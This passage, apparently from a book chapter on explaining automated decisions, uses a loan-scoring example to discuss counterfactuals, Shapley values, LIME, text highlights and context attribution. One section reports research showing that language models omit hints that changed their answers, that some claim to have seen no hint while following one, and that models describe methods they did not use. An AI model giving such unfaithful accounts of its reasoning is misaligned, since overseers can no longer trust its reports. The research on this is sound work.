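Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, makes a similar distinction between explaining and justifying a bank's refusal of a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debt ratio exceeds a threshold. The justification is that lending above the threshold would break the bank's responsible lending policy. An applicant can challenge the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figures, and the justification by appealing to another norm, such as fair lending.

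Confusing the cause of an output with the evidence behind the score or the policy for using it leaves people with an answer to an objection they didn't raise. An applicant who says "That missed payment isn't mine" is disputing the cause. Telling them that low scorers often default, though true, doesn't address whether the payment was theirs. An applicant who accepts the facts but thinks a minimum score of 500 is too strict for a small loan is disputing the policy, and explaining the formula again won't satisfy them.

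Chat assistants can cause a subtler confusion because they tend to phrase a justification for an output as if it were an account of what caused it. For example, "I arrived at $750 by multiplying 150 by $5" reads like a report of what happened, but it is only a justification given afterwards.

### The smallest change that flips the score

A lender can work out what caused a scoring model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. Its example explanation gives an income of £30,000 as the reason for refusing a loan and adds that £45,000 would have been enough.

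Among the many changes that would flip a result, the method looks for the smallest. For the loan, write x for the applicant's real facts, x′ for a changed set of facts, f for the scoring formula and d for the distance between the two sets. The task is then:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 500 and x′ feasible

"Feasible" means that a real applicant could have those facts. Wachter and colleagues fold the target into a single expression that the software used to train neural networks can also solve:

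min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the person wants. The squared term penalizes missing it, and the program keeps raising the weight λ until the result is close enough to y′.

The distance needs a common scale, because a change of one in income (€1,000) is not comparable to one more missed payment. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each factor by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical person in the data is from the median, and add up the results:

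d(x, x′) = sum over all factors k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Without scaling, the method can suggest impossible values. On data about law students, a version that used plain squared distances suggested grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 to students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

Three changes to a single factor would get the refused applicant to 500:

| Change, with the other factors fixed | New score |
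|---|---|
| No missed payment | 510 |
| Debt ratio of 32% instead of 42% | 500 |
| Income of €53,000 instead of €38,000 | 500 |

Which of these changes is smallest depends on the other applicants. If the MAD is €10,000 for income and 8 points for the debt ratio, the income change has a distance of 1.5 and the ratio change 1.25, so the ratio change is smaller. If incomes vary more and their MAD is €15,000, the same income change has a distance of 1.0 and becomes the smaller one. The formula fails for the missed payment when more than half of applicants have never missed one, because the MAD for that factor is then zero and the formula divides by it. Somebody has to set by hand how large a change one missed payment is.

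### Linked factors

The income figure in the table is also misleading. It treats a rise of €15,000 as if the debt ratio would stay at 42%, but the ratio is debt payments divided by income, so a higher income lowers it. The applicant pays 42% of €38,000, or €15,960 a year. If those payments stay the same and I is income in thousands of euros, the ratio is 1,596 / I percentage points and the score is

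560 + 2I − 3 × (1,596 / I) − 40

The score reaches 500 when I is about 44.2, so the applicant needs an income of roughly €44,200, which is €6,200 more than now. Of the 30 missing points, the higher income adds about 12 directly and about 18 by lowering the ratio.

The sentence "With an income of €53,000 and everything else unchanged, we would have approved you" is true of the formula, but as advice it overstates the raise the applicant needs by more than a factor of two, because other factors would change along with income. An applicant who hears "€15,000 more" may give up on a loan that an ordinary promotion would have secured.

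Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats factors as independent. They defended this by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and that a clerical error in one entry usually has nothing to do with the others. They added that a model of how facts like age, weight and number of pregnancies affect one another is very hard to build and to explain to lay people. The defence is reasonable for a missed payment recorded against the wrong person, but not for the loan example, where the factors are linked by a division that the lender performs itself. A designer should at least recalculate any factor that the system computes from another before publishing a counterfactual.

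*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that these explanations assume that a change in a factor corresponds to an action the person can take, that the factor matters only to this decision, and that the model will stay the same. But the refused applicant cannot go back and make the missed payment on time. If they spend a year paying down debt while the lender changes its formula, they may still be refused.

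### Choosing among true counterfactuals

All of the counterfactuals for the loan are true of the formula, and so are countless combinations, such as a slightly higher income with slightly lower debts. The lender usually chooses which to show, and Barocas and colleagues describe this as unchecked power for the decision maker. A lender could always pick the change that makes its formula look most sensible, or the one that leads people to buy another of its products, and every explanation it gave would still be true.

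Showing only some counterfactuals can hide a factor that matters, as the law-student data shows. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, and asked what would have given each of five students an average predicted score. The answer included being white for the two Black students, but only a different exam score for the other three. Someone who saw only those three answers would have no hint that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn that even if a counterfactual doesn't change race, race may still have played a part.

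They recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind. For a lender, two would often be enough, one pointing to a record the applicant can check and one describing a change the applicant could make. The lender should set the rule for choosing them in advance and apply it to everyone, so that an auditor can check whether the rule steers people.

### Asking a language model why

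A lender can rerun its formula with one fact changed, but users of a chat assistant usually just ask it why it gave an answer. When the home-office user types "Why did you say $750?", the software adds the question to the conversation, and the network generates new text as it would after any other message, without looking up a log of the earlier computation.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, concludes from this that such texts are not explanations of the model. They are further outputs, and there is no more reason to trust them about the model than to trust the answer about the world. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single message may change the answer, but in Sarkar's view it doesn't make the reasons better grounded. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are meant to explain. Users may mistake them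 for inside information about the model. For example, the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, directly observed a model describing a different method from the one it had used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

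The school method supports the answer 95 very well, since anyone can check it, but it is wrong as an account of how the model got that answer. The model need not be deceiving anyone. It probably learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and learned to add in whatever way gave right answers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour and believe them.

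### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning text looks more promising, because the model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer. Most evidence about whether it is faithful comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the model switches to B and check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version, which uses only wrong hints on questions that the model otherwise gets right. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

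In the founding study, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023, hints at a particular answer strongly shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention the hints in their reasoning (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason at length. They concluded that reasoning text is valuable for spotting unwanted behaviour, but that nobody should rely on it alone. Some reasoning models have written that they saw no hint in the question while following one.

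Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reran the experiment on three small open models, with three sets of questions and three types of hint. In every combination, the reasoning text left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. When the hint was in the page's metadata or in black squares marking an option, nearly all the texts left it out. (Another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and it agreed with human judges 80% of the time, so the exact rates are rough.)

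Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless dispute the usual conclusion that a reasoning text is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread over a whole network, so a missing hint may mean only that the text is incomplete. They tested this by generating 128 reasoning texts per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention it rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the metadata and the black squares, generating more texts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They also replaced whole reasoning texts with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, and in one setting in 60%. Where the answer changed, the text had contributed to it even though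 it left out the hint.

This is a fair correction to the claim that reasoning text is mere decoration, but it helps the ordinary user less. Someone who reads one text doesn't benefit if another of sixteen would have mentioned the professor. A reasoning text can be true in every sentence and still mislead, like a refusal letter that leaves out the missed payment. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so even an accurate text may cover less and less of what produced the answer.

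### What self-explanations do tell

Another weakness of the hint experiments is that they work only while models still fall for hints, and newer models do so less and less (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the paper that notes this, instead measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do in a slightly different case, which is closer to what a user wants from a causal reason.

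They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. An observer then had to predict the same model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. Five other language models served as observers, over 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of avoidable error that the explanation removed:

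gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to about 37%. No explanation could have removed all of the remaining error, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack. The difference is consistent but small. Explanations from the other models achieved gains of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from information that any capable model could supply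 after seeing the case and the answer.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but GPT-5.2 had the car swerve when the men and women were swapped. The gains were smallest for such dilemmas, at 6%, and largest for predicting diabetes, at 43%.

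These results count against Sarkar's title. A text that improves predictions of a model's behaviour gives people information about the model, whatever process wrote it. Sarkar's argument that this is impossible also depends on the model having no access to what shaped its first answer, but the later run uses the same network on the same conversation, so it can work out again much of what mattered the first time. Sarkar is right that an explanation isn't guaranteed to be accurate, and the reader of GPT-5.2's principle couldn't tell that it was misleading. The evidence comes from yes-or-no questions with a few listed facts, and Mayne and colleagues leave free text, such as a paragraph of tax advice, as an open problem.

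*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more doubtful about both self-explanations and the tests. The same model can give different answers and different explanations on different runs, so a single run proves little either way. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers worse.

### Training models to report on themselves

If models don't reliably report what influenced them, developers can try to train them to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that successful training would let anyone get an explanation by asking a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, without special tools or access to the network.

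*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the hint experiment for training. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with hints, removed each hint to see whether the answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. Before training, the copy correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would become in only 8.9% of cases. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half. After training, it was right in 83.4% of cases. A different model with the same training reached 58.1%, so some knowledge about a model seems easier for that model to learn than for another.

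Such training also changes how the model behaves, so the model could end up describing its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, reduced this problem by penalising the model for drifting from its old answers while it learned to explain them. Some drift remained, and when the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The researchers also altered the network's internal activity directly, and found that the alterations that changed an answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction.

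Another approach changes how models use their reasoning text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several training methods on arithmetic problems that came with hints. The hints were correct 75% of the time, so a model could score well just by copying them. The methods made the answer depend more on the model's written reasoning, and one of them also made the model better at resisting wrong hints.

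Some researchers doubt that any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments on models without such training. In one type, models seemed to read their own internal states, but a simple classifier that saw only the input did equally well. In another, models seemed to notice when researchers tampered with their internal activity. But four open models often reported tampering when the prompt was strange and there had been no tampering, which suggests that they were detecting something odd rather than the tampering itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that models monitor their own states.

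Interface designers can leave that dispute open. If a model correctly reports that its answer would change without a certain sentence, the user can act on the report whether or not the model produced it by introspection. But designers need to know whether this accuracy carries over to the questions users ask, and there is little evidence on that. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues worked mostly with small models and narrow tasks. *Looking Inward* (2024), an early study of models trained to predict their own behaviour, found that they did poorly when the behaviour was a long text such as a story. Li and colleagues want people to check such reports with stricter methods whenever the stakes are high.

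### Wording a designer can defend

The safest causal claim describes what happened when someone changed the input and ran the system again. The suggestions below use only causal claims of this kind and label anything else as support or policy.

**A scoring formula.** The lender can calculate every claim exactly, so it can be specific:

"You scored 470 and needed 500. Without the missed payment on your file, you would have scored 510. If that payment is not yours and you tell us, we will correct it. Under our current rules, an income of about €44,200 with the same yearly debt payments would also have been enough."

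If the applicant objects to the threshold, the lender should give its policy in a separate sentence: "We refuse applications below 500 to limit our losses."

**A scoring model too complex to read.** The lender can't describe the inner workings in a sentence, but it can rerun the case:

"We ran your application again without the missed payment, and the result was an approval. Other changes might have had the same effect."

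The second sentence matters because the lender has tested only some of the possible changes.

**A chat assistant's answer.** Sarkar suggests a disclaimer in which the assistant declares itself "incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then offers arguments for and against its answer. In view of the later evidence, "incapable" is too strong, but offering arguments under their proper name is sound advice:

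"You can check this figure with the IRS's simplified method, which allows $5 per square foot, and 150 × 5 = 750. This calculation supports the answer but is not a record of how the assistant produced it."

**Reasoning text.** If the interface shows it, a label should tell users what it is:

"The model wrote this before answering. It may leave out things that influenced the answer."

If the interface shows a summary, the label should mention that too.

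A causal claim about a chat answer requires several reruns, because the answers vary. With invented figures, the claim could read: "We asked the same question ten times with the words 'I am an employee' added. Nine of the ten answers allowed no deduction." The home-office user then knows which fact to check before filing. A company that doesn't want to pay for the reruns should leave out the causal claim and keep the calculation.

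## Saying which factors weighed, and how much

The missed payment alone was enough to change the refused applicant's result, but the score of 470 also depended on income and debt. An explanation of factor influence shows how much each of these three facts contributed to the score. Each contribution has to be measured from a starting point. For example, a debt ratio of 42% lowers a score only compared with some other ratio, and someone who reads "your debt ratio lowered your score" has to guess what that other ratio is.

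### The reference point

The loan formula is additive: it multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For such a formula, one line is enough to calculate influence:

contribution = weight × (this applicant's value − the reference value)

The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference point's score. The table compares the applicant with two invented reference points.

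| Factor | Weight | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Typical approved applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000) | +2 | 38 | 42 | −8 | 48 | −20 |
| Debt ratio (%) | −3 | 42 | 34 | −24 | 30 | −36 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 0 | −40 |
| Score | | 470 | 522 | −52 | 566 | −96 |

The main factor is the debt ratio when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and the missed payment when the applicant is compared with a typical approved one. Both rankings are correct, though the applicant and the formula are the same. If every factor is measured from zero, income even counts in the applicant's favour, at +76.

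A lender that tells an applicant "your debt ratio counted most" also has to say what the comparison was, such as the average applicant. A refused applicant usually expected approval, so approved applicants are the natural comparison. A loan officer who wants to know what is unusual about the case may prefer the average of everyone who applies. As with counterfactuals, the lender should settle the choice in advance and apply it to everyone.

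### Splitting an effect that two factors share

Many models are not additive. Suppose the lender takes off an extra 30 points when the debt ratio is above 40% and the applicant has also missed a payment. The refused applicant now scores 440. Neither fact alone triggers the penalty, so it isn't obvious which of them to attribute the 30 points to.

The usual answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Start with every factor at its reference value. Switch the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. Do this for every possible order of switching. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. In symbols, for factor i out of n factors:

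φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. |S| is the number of factors in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before i.

For the penalty, measured from a typical approved applicant, there are two orders to consider:

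| Order of switching | Change at the debt ratio | Change at the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 0 | −30 |
| Missed payment first | −30 | 0 |
| Average | −15 | −15 |

Adding these to the earlier contributions gives −51 for the debt ratio, −55 for the missed payment and −20 for income. They sum to −126, and 566 − 126 = 440.

The even split comes from a rule about fair division. Nobody could observe it by experiment, because correcting one of the two facts removes either the whole penalty or none of it. An applicant could understandably, but wrongly, read "−15" as the size of a possible gain.

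The average of all applicants is a further difficulty here because it includes half a missed payment, and the penalty rule doesn't cover that case. Software usually avoids this by comparing the applicant with many real people in turn and averaging the results. With 20 factors, there are more than a million sets of factors to try, so most programs sample only some of them, and the figures vary a little from run to run.

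### Estimates for models that nobody can read

A deletion test is simpler. It sets one factor to its reference value, leaves the others alone and runs the model again. With the extra penalty in force, lowering the debt ratio to 30% raises the score from 440 to 506, so the test attributes 66 points to the debt ratio. The reverse test gives the typical approved applicant a debt ratio of 42% and changes nothing else, which lowers the score by 36 points. The Shapley value was 51. All three figures use the same formula, applicant and reference point, and all are calculated correctly. They differ only in how they count the shared penalty. Deletion counts it in full for both factors, so its three results add up to 156 points, when the actual gap is 126.

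LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one case. It generates many fictional applicants who resemble the real one, scores each one with the model, and fits an additive formula to those scores. The formula's weights are the explanation. Local faithfulness measures how well the formula fits by averaging the squared gap between its scores and the model's over the fictional applicants.

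For the original loan formula, LIME would return the weights +2, −3 and −40. Each weight is a slope, the effect of one more unit of that factor. The weights cannot be ranked as they stand, because a missed payment and a percentage point of debt are different units. They also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If all the invented applicants have debt ratios between 41% and 43%, the weights will not reflect what happens at 40%.

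This explains a common complaint, which *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises, that almost identical cases can receive very different explanations while the output stays the same. The paper adds that anyone who disputes a LIME or Shapley explanation is disputing an approximation that a different system built. That claim is too strong for a three-factor formula, where the Shapley value is calculated exactly on the real model. It is fair for LIME on a neural network, and the lender should then call the figures estimates.

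The lender can easily detect disagreement between methods by running two of them. If they rank different factors first, the lender can report the factors that both identify, without ranking them. It can also choose the method that fits the user's question. A deletion test answers "What would happen if this one fact were different?", and a Shapley value answers "How does my score divide up?"

### Highlights in a text

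When the input is text, each word or passage can be a factor, and the ones that influenced the output are usually highlighted. Suppose the home-office user uploads the IRS page and a letter from their employer, and the assistant answers $750. Highlights could show that the answer depended on the line about $5 per square foot and not at all on the letter. That would matter because an employee cannot claim the deduction.

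Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, compared four ways of computing highlights:

- Deletion replaces each piece of text with a blank and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls.
- Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one, and adds up how sensitive the answer is to each piece along the way.
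- Attention uses the network's own attention weights, which govern how much each earlier piece feeds into the next. The method takes one component from the last layer, the one that did most for the answer, and shows its weights.
- MechLight, the researchers' own method, looks through all layers for the component that most favoured the chosen answer over its rival, and shows where that component attended.

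Testing highlights is hard because nobody normally knows which text a model used. To avoid this problem, the researchers used false passages, including one that placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" is relying on memory, and one that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage.

The results were poor. Where a passage contradicted the model's memory, deletion highlights removed about 20% of the uncertainty over which of the two the answer came from. MechLight removed about 17%, and the other two methods about 9%. With two competing passages, MechLight did best, at about 25%. All four methods were less accurate on long texts, and all were biased by position. In long texts, deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, and these biases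 remained when the passages were swapped. The researchers also examined 200 cases in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but none of the top five highlights fell on the answer. The highlights were often on words like "The", on names near the answer or on the question itself.

These models were small, with up to 7 billion parameters, and gave one-word answers, so the percentages may not carry over to a current assistant that writes paragraphs. Still, such an assistant handles longer texts, and every method got worse on those.

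Highlights can look sensible to people and still leave out words the model used. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of passages on two older models. A pair of passages might link "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Pairs of passages came closer than single words to what human readers had marked, and in 9 of 12 comparisons they best helped a second model predict the first one's output. But removing the highlighted words changed the output most often when the highlights were single words or pairs of words, so the pairs of passages tended to leave out more of what the model had used.

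### Crediting an answer to supplied documents

An assistant that answers from several documents needs to score units larger than words. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the main tools. ContextCite hides random selections of passages, records how likely the original answer remains each time, and fits an additive formula to the results, much as LIME does. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage in turn, which takes less computation than measuring it directly. TracLLM adds a search that makes such scores practical to compute for long texts, and TokenShapley applies Shapley-style averaging to small pieces of text.

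All four can give a passage a score near zero even though it fully supports the answer. If the model learned the IRS rate in training, removing the IRS page won't change its answer of $750. To measure this, Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings of passages for a model before and after further training. On one open model, the two rankings overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that deleting the selected sentences has a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory.

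The low score is correct as a statement about cause, since the page did not change the answer, though Trinh and colleagues treat it as a failure of the method. The error comes when a user or a program takes "no influence" to mean "irrelevant" and discards the page that would have let someone check the figure. An interface should therefore use separate labels for influence ("changed the answer") and evidence ("supports the answer").

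It takes less work to have the assistant name what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this on questions where the user had suggested an answer. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion present but at most once in four runs without it. They counted it as having no influence if the model also gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without it.

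When a suggestion changed their answer, nine of eleven frontier models credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50, the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. A user who writes "I think it's $750, right?" and gets a yes therefore cannot tell from the assistant's statement whether it would have said $750 anyway.

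Training improved the model's closing statements considerably. Zhou and colleagues reran each question without the suggestion, corrected the closing statement to match what had happened, and trained the model on the corrected versions. The score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to report the influence in its reasoning text instead gave a score of 0.74 for the reasoning but left the final answer at 0.50. Even after training on the corrected statements, the model's statements were wrong about one time in six, and they barely improved for notes in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users often can't see). A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at crediting other sources, such as tool outputs. For anything important, Zhou and colleagues recommend also rerunning the question without the document.

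### Factors that overlap

Overlap between factors also distorts their reported influence in scoring models. Suppose the lender records the debt ratio twice, once from the applicant and once from a credit bureau, and the formula gives each a weight of −1.5. The scores stay the same, but compared with a typical approved applicant, each record now contributes −18. Income, at −20, moves to second place, so an applicant would think debt mattered less than it did. A typical sign of overlap is that retraining the model changes the ranking of factors but hardly changes the scores. The developer can fix this by adding up the contributions of factors that measure nearly the same thing and reporting them as one.

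The methods also create cases that could not exist. The lender calculates the debt ratio from income, yet a Shapley calculation or a LIME sample will change one while holding the other fixed. A model may behave strangely on combinations that were not in its training data, and the explanation then describes that behaviour.

Some versions of the Shapley value avoid impossible cases by filling in the unswitched factors with values typical of similar people. These versions can attribute part of a score to a factor that the model never uses. The loan formula doesn't include age, but if younger applicants earn less on average, learning that an applicant is 25 lowers their expected score, and the calculation attributes that drop to age. The lender would then be falsely telling the applicant that it marked them down for their age. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should find out which version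 their software computes.

### Influence read as advice

Changing a factor lower on the list can raise the score more than changing the one at the top, which people naturally take as the thing to change. In the comparison with all applicants, the debt ratio is at the top, with −24. If the applicant pays off debts until the ratio reaches the average of 34%, the −24 disappears and the score rises to 494, which is still a refusal. Removing the missed payment, second with −20, adds 40 points and brings approval. A raise of about €6,200 would also have been enough, although income is last with −8, because a higher income also lowers the debt ratio.

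The comparison with an average person is one cause of this. Another is that a contribution covers the whole distance from the reference point to the applicant's value, and the model may respond quite differently to small changes near that value. Suppose two lenders use formulas that both take off 36 points as the debt ratio goes from 30% to 42%. The first takes off 3 points for each percentage point. The second takes off nothing up to 40%, takes off 60 points once the ratio passes 40%, and then gives back 12 for each percentage point above 40%. Both would report "debt ratio: −36". If an applicant at 42% reduces the ratio to 41%, the first score rises by 3 points and the second falls by 12.

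*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that for reasonably flexible models, a family of methods that includes Shapley values and integrated gradients can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds when a factor changes. A year earlier, Huang and Marques-Silva constructed classifiers for which Shapley values rank irrelevant factors above relevant ones. These are worst-case results, and they don't apply to additive formulas. For other models, they are a good reason to answer "What should I change?" with a counterfactual, which comes from running the model on the changed input.

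### Influence read as proof

A list of sensible factors can make a decision look right even when the data behind it is wrong. "Missed payments: −40" is what one would expect from a careful lender, but the entry would look the same if someone else's missed payments had been recorded in the applicant's file by mistake. The figure shows how the formula used the record but doesn't show whether the record is accurate.

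Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that, contrary to what many researchers have hoped, a strange explanation mostly fails to expose a wrong decision. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, something seems to have gone wrong, and the applicant could object. But even if the applicant's intuition is correct, its clash with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error about somebody similar, which doesn't establish that it makes one about this applicant.

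Their counterexample has a single factor x between 0 and 1, and a person's true chance of repaying is x. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong, estimating the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

For an applicant at 0.6, LIME gives a downward slope, so a better applicant would get a lower estimate, which is absurd. The model does make mistakes nearby, since it estimates 0.9 at 0.55. But it estimates 0.8 for this applicant, whose true value is 0.6, and both are above 0.5, so approval is the right decision. The model refuses another applicant, at 0.2, with an estimate of 0.4. A counterfactual shows that someone at 0.26 would have been approved, and the refused applicant may well feel wronged by so small a difference. But the refusal was correct, and the mistake would be approving the applicant at 0.26.

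The proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which finds conditions that are enough to determine the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same result for other methods but have not proved it. They consider one variant of Shapley values, mentioned in a footnote, even weaker because it relies on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is similarly pessimistic about whether counterfactuals give people enough grounds to demand that a decision be revoked.

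Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should matter to a lender that takes its own principles seriously. The first is that a fact was wrong. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else and the corrected score is 510, the lender has to withdraw the refusal. The second is a relevant fact that the model didn't use. The third is disagreement about the applicant among models that are equally accurate overall. Such models can disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. If 70 of 100 of these models refuse the applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct.

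The last kind is weaker than the other two. With a split of 70 to 30, the refusal could still be right, so the split seems a better reason to send the case to a person than to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that finding such splits takes a lot of computing, because the lender has to train many models, but they still want lenders to tell people how much the models' results differ in their case. Their other recommendations are easier to carry out. Lenders should show people the facts used about them, let them try a limited number of other values in the model, and accept additional evidence. Knowing how much each factor influenced the result would still help an applicant with forty recorded facts decide which ones to check first.

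### How specific a factor must be

An applicant can check a factor only if the explanation names it precisely. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises an example from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. A rejected job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant is told that the employer required twelve months of relevant experience and the record showed four, they can ask whether the record is complete, whether the employer applied the requirement properly, and whether it drew the right conclusion.

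The same scale applies to the loan:

| What the lender writes | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Credit information" | Nothing in particular |
| "Missed payments" | Guess which record the lender means |
| "One missed payment, in March 2026" | Check whether it happened and whose it was |
| "One missed payment, in March 2026, which took 40 points off your score. You were 30 points short." | Also see that this record decided the result |

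Precise values matter more than precise points. An applicant who knows the date of the payment but not its weight can still dispute it, and one who knows only that "credit information" cost 40 points cannot. Lenders who worry about revealing their formulas could therefore leave out the points and keep the values. Where the lender is willing to show both, a complete statement of influence might read:

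"You scored 470. A typical approved applicant scores 566. Of the 96-point difference, 40 points come from your one missed payment (the typical applicant has none), 36 from your debt-to-income ratio (42% against 30%) and 20 from your income (€38,000 against €48,000). This comparison does not show what you would need to change, and it is right only if the information about you is correct."

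## Giving a simplified account of how the system works

A refused applicant often asks about cases that the lender hasn't scored yet, such as whether it would help to pay off the car first or take a new job at the same salary. A causal reason compares one output with one alternative, so each new question needs a new run of the model. A simplified account lets the applicant work out many of the answers alone. For example, an applicant who knows that debt lowers the score and job history doesn't count can tell that paying off the car will help and the new job won't. Researchers call such an account a global explanation because it covers the system's behaviour in general, whereas a local explanation covers a single output.

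### Mental models

Users have some idea of how a system works before anyone explains it to them. *Mental Models*, another chapter of Google PAIR's design guidebook, defines this idea, a mental model, as "a person's understanding of how something works and how their actions affect it". A mental model can be crude and still useful. People who believe that a computer keeps only what they have saved will save their work before switching it off, even if they know nothing about disks.

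Using a system does little to correct a user's wrong idea of how it works. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used a music recommender as they liked for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, such as how it decided that two artists were similar. The researchers then tested whether people could predict the system's behaviour by asking which of four actions would best steer a radio station towards a given goal. The people with the longer lesson did better on the first day and were still ahead on the fifth. The others did not improve significantly, but their confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, level with the better-informed group.

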